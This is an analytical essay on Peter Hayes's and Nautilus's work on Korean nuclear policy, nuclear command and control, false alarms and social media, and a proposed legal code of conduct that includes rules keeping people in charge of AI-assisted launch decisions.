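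Hayes also says that advocates of a South Korean bomb ignore American interests. He argues that it would give Kim an excuse to build weapons faster, lead Japan to follow, and end any hope of Chinese help. He added that Americans would oppose it "at least so long as Donald Trump is not in the Oval Office". Trump returned to office in January 2025, so by Hayes's account Seoul can no longer take that opposition for granted.

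The other two flaws, according to Hayes, are that the advocates believe two Koreas with minutes to decide could fight a controlled nuclear war, and that they have given up on denuclearization. He compares the two states to scorpions in a bottle and borrows the phrase "mutual probable destruction" from a 1982 study by John On-Fat Wong. He thinks denuclearization may take as long as the four decades the North spent arming. As a first step, he proposed a direct line between the American president and Kim, to reduce Kim's fear of a surprise attack.

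### The Washington Declaration

In January 2023 Yoon said publicly that South Korea might build nuclear weapons. On April 26 he and President Joe Biden issued the Washington Declaration, in which South Korea restated its commitment not to build them and the United States offered new assurances. Three days later, in *Dissecting the Washington Declaration*, Hayes (2023) discussed what he saw as the declaration's five elements.

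Biden promised a "swift, overwhelming and decisive response" to a North Korean nuclear attack and warned in spoken remarks that such an attack would end the regime. Hayes compares this to Trump's threat of "fire and fury" in 2017. He argues that North Korea's political system treats the leader and the nation as one, so its people would understand the warning as a threat to destroy them all.

The declaration also offered talks without preconditions. Hayes dismisses the offer because in practice the allies were isolating and sanctioning the North and giving nothing in return. He calls military pressure without diplomacy a pair of scissors with one blade. He warned that a 2018 agreement that had kept the border fairly calm might soon collapse, and by mid-2024 both Koreas had abandoned it.

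Hayes thought there was little substance in the promise that the American and South Korean presidents would consult after a North Korean attack. The United States committed only to make "every effort" to consult, and the arrangement would work only if the South Korean president were still alive. It also does not cover attacks on Japan or Guam.

A new Nuclear Consultative Group was meant to give Seoul a part in planning. Hayes expected it to involve broad tabletop exercises but give Seoul no say over targets. He could find only one practical job for South Korean forces, and the allies already planned for it. They would destroy radars and anti-aircraft missiles on North Korea's coast before American bombers arrived from Guam, three to four hours away, or from the continental United States, ten to twelve hours away.

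Visits by submarines armed with nuclear missiles came last. Navy records that Nautilus obtained show two such visits in 1981, the most recent before the declaration. Hayes guessed there would be one or two more visits before the submarines returned to the open Pacific, where they are much harder to attack.

Hayes concludes that Yoon had changed nothing of substance in American policy but had still made the region less safe. Both can be true only if words alone can raise the danger, and Hayes believes that they can, at least when they threaten Kim. Later events support his doubts about the assurances. According to *The Goldilocks Fallacy* (Sohn and Lee, 2026), the allies agreed in 2024 that the South's part in an American nuclear operation would consist of exercises and training. On August 16, 2026, Trump called North Korea "unthreatening and respectful" in a social media post and ordered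 his defense secretary to scale back joint exercises.

### How a nuclear war might begin

Starting in 2021, Nautilus worked with Nagasaki University's nuclear abolition center (RECNA) and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) to study how nuclear weapons might come to be used in Northeast Asia. David von Hippel was the main author of the first report, and Hayes contributed to it. APLN describes a three-stage plan: define plausible cases of nuclear use, calculate their effects, then work out which policies would help.

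*Possible Nuclear Use Cases in Northeast Asia* (Von Hippel, 2022) follows each case from its trigger through the first use of a weapon to the consequences and possible endings. The Nautilus Institute introduced the report as containing 21 cases and later referred to "the thirty", but the report sets out only fifteen in full. North Korea strikes first in five, the United States or South Korea in five, Russia in two, and China in one, over Taiwan. Of the remaining two, one involves a country that has no nuclear weapons today and the other a terrorist group. The higher totals probably include cases the report only sketches, since it also has a section on further possibilities and "wild cards".

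Many of the cases depend on one side misreading the other, on a leader's personality, or on a failure of communication, sometimes within a single military. In one, the weapon fails to explode and the intended victim chooses not to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The authors recommend reliable lines of communication between adversaries, clear orders for commanders who lose contact with their leaders, and a promise by every nuclear-armed state never to use nuclear weapons first.

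RECNA's *Humanitarian Impacts of Nuclear Weapons Use in Northeast Asia* (2023) presents the second stage, in which the group modeled five of the cases. According to Shatabhisha Shetty of the leadership network, the work estimated both deaths and effects on health. The estimates measure the severity of a given war but not its likelihood, and the first report describes its cases as plausible rather than probable. The project therefore strengthens Hayes's warning about the harm a mistake could cause, but it cannot show whether a South Korean bomb would make a mistake more likely. The final report, Jackson's *What Should Be Done?* (2024), discusses policies for prevention.

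### The case for a Southern bomb

The political scientists Robert Kelly and Min-Hyung Kim wrote about South Korean nuclear armament in Foreign Affairs in January 2025. In *Original Version of My Foreign Affairs Essay on South Korean Nuclearization*, Kelly (2025) restored an argument the editors had cut. He argues that the United States limited its help to Ukraine because of Russia's nuclear threats, and he expects it to treat South Korea the same way in a second Korean war, especially under Trump.

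The argument for a South Korean bomb is hard to dismiss, because an American president who defended Seoul might have to risk an American city. A threat to retaliate would be easier to believe from a South Korean president, whose own country would already be under attack. Hayes counts American warheads and submarines, but his opponents doubt that a president would use them. American policy has since given them more reason for doubt. Perry World House's *The Future of Extended Deterrence with South Korea* notes that the US defense strategy of January 2026 describes the South as able to take primary responsibility for deterring the North.

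Ukraine is an imperfect comparison, because it had no alliance with Washington and no American troops stationed there. Hayes also draws a different lesson from the war, that nuclear weapons did not enable Russia to conquer a smaller neighbor. Russia's nuclear arsenal may have limited Western help without winning the war. If so, a South Korean government would have reason to worry about American support but less reason to expect defeat.

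Some favor a middle course. Vipin Narang, a former Pentagon official, said in July 2026 that a South Korean nuclear arsenal would bring long-term pain and risk, and preferred American cruise missiles on submarines. Sohn and Lee object that this leaves every decision and every weapon under American control, and ask why South Korea should have a smaller role than the NATO allies whose aircraft would deliver American bombs in wartime. Hayes had called the NATO arrangement the most realistic form of nuclear sharing, then ruled it out as a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His legal objection is weaker than he makes it sound, since the United States has defended the same arrangement in Europe for decades.

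### The case for sanctions

Hayes's support for engaging North Korea has a different set of opponents. Ho-Young Ahn, a former South Korean ambassador to Washington, makes their case in *Not a Time for Arms Control With North Korea*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Ahn opposes both a Southern "Plan B" and any American shift from eliminating the North's arsenal to limiting it. He expects that the North would demand an end to sanctions and a weaker alliance in return for any deal, then spend the money it gained on weapons. He thinks the South would then face a permanent nuclear power, and that China and Russia would see the outcome as a victory.

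Ahn cites an economic model by South Korean researchers in which sanctions cut the North's manufacturing output by 12.9 percent and its real income by 15.3 percent. Ahn argues that these large losses have held back the North's navy and armored forces, but they don't show that the North has changed its policy. Ahn concedes that thirty years of effort have had little success, that the nuclear program has grown under Kim, and that the North has declared since 2022 that it would use nuclear weapons pre-emptively against the South. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions, and Ahn suspects Russia of sending more cash, fuel and food to the North.

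Hayes and Ahn both want the North to disarm eventually, but they disagree over whether it will bargain honestly once the pressure eases. The 1994 freeze is the best evidence for Hayes, because it stopped known plutonium production for eight years. It also supports Ahn, since American officials accused the North in 2002 of secretly working on enriched uranium, another route to a bomb. At most, engagement has slowed the program at times. It is harder to judge whether a Southern arsenal would deter the North or provoke it, because the South has never had one. The North's talk of pre-emption fits Hayes's fear that Kim would strike early, although a government may also say such things to discourage an attack.

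Hayes's support for engagement has more backing now than it did under Yoon. *A nuclear North Korea requires US and South Korea to rethink strategy* (Reddy 2026) describes a November study in which the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, urges both governments to abandon assumptions that no longer hold now that the North has nuclear weapons. But the North may have less to gain from a bargain than it did in 1994. It has written its status as a "responsible" nuclear state into its constitution, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han 2026).

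In *Nuclear Weapons Law and the Korean Nuclear Conundrum*, published on October 25, Hayes (2026) asks what international law can do about the threat, use and spread of nuclear weapons in Korea. He concludes that law alone cannot stop nuclear threats or use, but that it supplies "the vocabulary and instruments" for a settlement. NAPSNet's 1997 forum had similarly begun with a lawyer's account of how to end the Korean War.

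## How Hayes came to study nuclear command and new technology

The Korean crisis of August 1976 was partly a problem of command. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019), in *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, write that President Gerald Ford in effect let a general in the field restart the Korean War, possibly with tactical nuclear weapons, if the North interfered with trimming a tree. The outcome could therefore have depended on who had the authority to act and what that person knew at the time.

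Hayes had touched on command systems in *American Lake*, but began to study them as a separate subject in February 2015, before the MacArthur Foundation began funding such work. In *Nuclear command-and-control in the Millennials era*, Hayes (2015) treats the systems of the nine nuclear-armed states as a single "meta-system". Each state uses sensors to watch the others' forces. If one state puts its bombers on alert, a second may notice and do the same, and the first may mistake that response for the start of an attack. War could result even if every radar and officer performed as intended. By Hayes's count, the number of pairs of states or blocs that threatened each other with nuclear weapons had grown from seven at the height of the Cold War to sixteen.

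Hayes also worried that American nuclear and conventional forces shared networks that were easy to disrupt. In March 2011 an earthquake in Japan damaged eight undersea cables and knocked out most military communications to Korea. He proposed separate networks, impartial warning from third parties, and slower decisions. He favored slower decisions even though a missile from a submarine could arrive in 5 to 15 minutes, because he thought more data in so short a time might only make leaders overconfident. He also wondered what would happen if missile crews with smartphones began getting warnings from Twitter.

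### The grants and the first answers

The MacArthur Foundation made five awards that dealt with these questions, worth $1.65 million in all:

| Year | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $150,000 | Explore how improvements in American NC3 bear on the future arsenal |
| 2017 | $600,000 | Set up a working group to draft an international NC3 code of conduct |
| 2018 | $50,000 | Look for remedies to false alarms that social media amplify |
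| 2019 | $600,000 | Improve understanding of the personal accountability of people who run nuclear operations |
| 2021 | $250,000 | General support, with a focus on NC3 |

Hayes gave a partial answer to the 2016 question in April 2018, in slides for a seminar at the Middlebury Institute in California. In *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, Hayes (2018) starts from a 1987 estimate by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary. Carter had counted 730 important American command sites that the Soviet Union might attack. Hayes assumed that the number had not changed and added the 794 missiles and bombers the United States planned to have in 2018, for a total of 1,524 targets. At two warheads each, Russia would need 3,048, but Hayes credited it with only 1,862. The United States might therefore be safer with fewer weapons and more command posts.

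The calculation shows only that Russia could not hit everything. Russia would need just 286 warheads to attack the 143 sites in Carter's top category. Hayes also counts every submarine missile as a separate target, although one submarine carries many. Carter's own reason for thinking that American forces could still retaliate was that some command posts would be in the air.

### False alarms and social media

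In August 2017, while Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un were trading nuclear threats, people on Guam received an accidental danger warning. That September, American families in South Korea received fake evacuation orders. In January 2018, Hawaii authorities mistakenly announced an incoming missile, and Japan's public broadcaster made the same mistake three days later. In *Reducing the Risk That Social Media Storms Trigger Nuclear War*, Hayes (2018) considers the fake evacuation orders the most dangerous of the four incidents because North Korean analysts probably treat the departure of American civilians as a sign of a coming attack.

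The United States can check a rumor against its satellites and radars, but a state with weak sensors may have little other information. Its leaders might learn of an attack, real or imagined, from social media. Hayes did not think the platforms could solve this by issuing denials, because a government planning a surprise attack would spread denials too, and a sudden wave of them would look suspicious. He proposed an independent warning center that would combine seismic monitors, small satellites and reports from people living near nuclear bases. He also suggested that flash mobs film launch sites with smartphones, though North Korea seems unlikely to allow this.

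Nautilus and two partner organizations held a workshop on the problem in October 2018. Participants worked through four hypothetical crises, which the Nautilus Institute's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019) summarizes. In one, Chinese missiles are in flight during a crisis over Taiwan. American commanders do not know whether the warheads are nuclear, or whether they will hit Guam and Okinawa or land in the sea nearby. China first turns off aggressive social media at home. It also asks businessmen, politicians and religious leaders to persuade Washington not to retaliate. In another crisis, set in Korea, trusted outsiders offer themselves as hostages.

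The participants concluded that people may use social media to try to provoke a nuclear attack, and that some of those who assess warnings or make nuclear decisions will probably see the posts. Their evidence, from anti-vaccination campaigns, gang violence and terrorism, shows that posts can spread fear quickly, but not that a warning officer would believe them. Hayes's essay gives no case of a nuclear-armed state raising its alert because of a post. In contrast, *Risky Business*, from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), presents social media as a safeguard in Hawaii, where it helped make up for the failure of the official alert system. Both views may be right, since a post that calms people in Honolulu could still confuse an analyst in Pyongyang.

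### Fifty experts at Stanford

The larger meeting on command systems took place on January 22 and 23, 2019, at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Nautilus convened it with Stanford's Preventive Defense Project and Technology for Global Security, and the MacArthur Foundation funded it. The
 number of experts is given as fifty in the report that followed, but as "about 30" plus observers in an appendix. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. Hayes and Binoy Kampmark of Nautilus wrote the synthesis report with Philip Reiner of Technology for Global Security and Deborah Gordon of the Preventive Defense Project, and published it that May.

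They count fourteen NC3 systems, although only nine states have nuclear weapons. The other five belong to Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, the NATO members that might deliver American bombs in wartime and so need a way to receive and carry out the orders. Turkey's current role is unclear. South Africa dismantled its system along with its weapons, but that system can still be studied as a fifteenth. The workshop covered ten systems.

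Hayes and colleagues conclude that the American system urgently needs replacing and that complexity is the main danger in replacing it. The United States had more than a hundred separate NC3 systems, many of them decades old, while China was adding new technology to a much simpler base. Their best example is an American communications terminal meant to serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Programmers wrote 1.3 million lines of code for it between 2002 and 2010, and it generated more than a hundred reports of anomalies. Later testing found that software faults had blocked some emergency messages to nuclear forces and corrupted others. Several participants were relieved to hear that engineers could build a radically simpler system.

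The authors also expected a thorough redesign to make it less important to be able to launch before enemy missiles land, except in a long crisis. They wanted commanders of different states to be in regular contact and to share warning data and perhaps electronic locks for warheads. Their own examples show how hard this would be. American and Russian officials had almost stopped discussing such things after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and Pakistan had refused help because it feared revealing its weapon designs.

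### From a satellite to a nuclear alert

In one of the report's scenarios, Russia attacks American satellites after its short-range conventional missiles are shot down in a conventional war. If those satellites also serve the nuclear forces, American commanders lose some of their ability to detect a nuclear attack or send orders. They cannot be sure whether Russia only wants its next conventional missiles to get through, because a nuclear attack on the United States might well begin the same way. They put their forces on alert, Russia sees the alert, and each side has a reason to fear that the other will strike first. Hayes and his colleagues take the scenario only as far as an accelerating "escalatory spiral", but the later steps follow from Hayes's idea of a meta-system.

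They suggest that great powers might have to give up attacking each other's conventional command systems at the start of a war. In an essay for a follow-up workshop in October 2019, Bracken (2024), a Yale political scientist, similarly warned against disrupting an enemy's communications, and thought the United States had not decided whether to do so. Such attacks are hard to give up because they are a good way to win a conventional war.

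Separate satellites for nuclear forces would remove part of the danger, and Hayes had asked for separate systems in 2015. According to the workshop report, full separation is unlikely, and there are sound military reasons against it. One is that an enemy who fears nuclear retaliation may leave a shared satellite alone. But that protection works only if the enemy knows what the satellite does, and it may not hold once a state is losing a war.

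### AI, cyber operations and other new technology

The report does not identify speakers, so its remarks on technology cannot be assumed to be Hayes's opinions. The participants saw AI, cyber operations, quantum computing and hypersonic weapons as both promising and dangerous. Some thought AI could make deterrence more stable by improving data processing and early warning. But machine learning was mostly untested outside controlled settings and open to manipulation, and there were several warnings about the hype around it. Participants expected people to stay involved for the foreseeable future. They thought China might adopt AI too eagerly, and could not tell whether it wanted a fully automatic system.

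They had a more specific worry about cyber operations, that compromised or badly designed software could misreport a launch, mischaracterize an attack or make weapons fail. Secrecy made this harder to prevent, because officials who planned cyberattacks could not always see what the defenders knew. Quantum communications might give one side unbreakable codes and so push a weaker enemy to take more risks. Hypersonic missiles would leave less time to work out whether a warhead was nuclear.

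Hayes's 2018 slides list "disruptive AI" among the pressures on NC3, along with North Korea and false alarms. In his opening speech at Stanford, he said that AI, quantum and cyber technologies were only beginning to be understood and might fundamentally change what NC3 does. Hayes (2021) argues in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific* that new technology may reduce errors and with them the risk of nuclear war. But he argues that it may also weaken leaders' confidence that their command systems would survive an attack, which would give them a reason to strike first.

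### The case for better machines

Carter's 1987 study, as Hayes summarizes it, provides a good argument for automation. Warning sensors routinely disagree, and adding more can worsen the confusion. Carter thought a clearer picture of an attack and fewer sensor failures would reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Software that can reconcile conflicting readings in seconds would seem to meet this need. Russia already relies on algorithms to interpret its warning data, and workshop participants heard that the person monitoring them rarely has to step in.

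The workshop also included a demonstration of a calculator for false positives, because people tend to underestimate how many alarms are false. Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack comes on one day in a million, and that the warning system never misses one but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. There would be about 100 false alarms for each true one, so any given alarm would have roughly a 1 percent chance of being real. Software that prevented nine-tenths of the false alarms would raise that chance to about 9 percent. Most alarms would still be false, and commanders who had come to trust the software might be quicker to believe them.

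Past false alarms support both sides. In 1979, screens at several American command centers showed a full-scale Soviet attack, and ten interceptors took off. The alarm lasted six minutes, until staff checked directly with the radar and satellite sites. It involved new software and happened during a test on a new computer that also supported the live displays. In 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook a natural phenomenon for American missiles, an error that better software might have prevented. Testing cannot fully settle the matter, because nobody can try out a warning system against a real nuclear attack.

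### Commanders and the law

The 2017 grant was for a code of conduct, and Hayes proposed one again at Stanford, citing a 2002 code on ballistic missiles as a model. Nautilus eventually published a draft by Emily Crawford, a professor of international law at the University of Sydney, where Hayes has his honorary post. Nautilus also funded the project, according to the university's *Nuclear warfare and international law*. Crawford's proposal first appeared in a journal in 2025. *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* (Crawford, 2026) updates it for NAPSNet, and *A Code of Conduct for Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (Crawford, 2027) is a book on the subject.

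Six of the code's fifteen rules restate existing law and draw heavily on *Implications of International Law for Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*, by William Boothby and Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg. Boothby had written a paper for the Stanford workshop, so the workshop probably had some influence on the code. The other nine rules recommend good practice, including dedicated communications for nuclear forces and secure hotlines, which Hayes also favors for Washington and Pyongyang.

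Two of the legal rules concern the personal accountability that the 2019 grant was meant to clarify. A commander can be guilty of a war crime for ordering an illegal attack or for failing to stop subordinates from carrying one out. Subordinates must refuse a manifestly illegal order and cannot use obedience as a defense. Crawford wants everyone who operates nuclear weapons to learn these rules and legal advisers to take part at every stage of a launch decision.

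It can be hard to tell whether an order to use nuclear weapons is "manifestly" illegal. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that most uses of nuclear weapons would be unlawful, but could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. An officer with a few minutes to act can hardly be expected to settle that question. Participants at Stanford also pointed out that states which consider their nuclear weapons legal may not regard an authenticated order to use them as manifestly illegal. The law is clearest in extreme cases, such as an order to commit genocide.

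In the 2021 essay, Hayes calls for a further check, an international norm against letting one person alone decide to launch. An American president can order a launch alone, and Kim probably can too. In Russia, three officials hold the codes and at least two must agree, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein. Hayes concedes that a determined leader might get around an official who refused. Critics at Stanford replied that involving more people would slow the decision in a crisis and might give less rational people a say in it. The delay would matter less if states came to rely less on launching within minutes, as the workshop report expects.

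Crawford's code would require two people to agree to every launch, ending the American president's sole authority. It would not be binding, but Crawford takes encouragement from the 2002 missile code, which 144 states have joined, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France and India. Its members, however, are asked to announce missile launches and describe their policies once a year, not to change who can start a nuclear war. In the University of Sydney's *Global code urged to prevent nuclear launch errors amid AI threats* (2025), Crawford argues that the new code is still worth trying because no nuclear-armed state shows any sign of giving up its weapons.

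The code also covers AI, which armed forces have adopted much more widely since the Stanford meeting. Crawford warns that an AI system could fail because of corrupted data, or because its operators trust it too much or too little. One rule would keep people in the decision chain at all times and forbid governments from leaving a launch to software. Under another, AI should not replace either of the two people who must agree. Neither rule would stop a government from using AI to interpret its warning data, so a president could make the final decision while relying entirely on AI to know what was happening.
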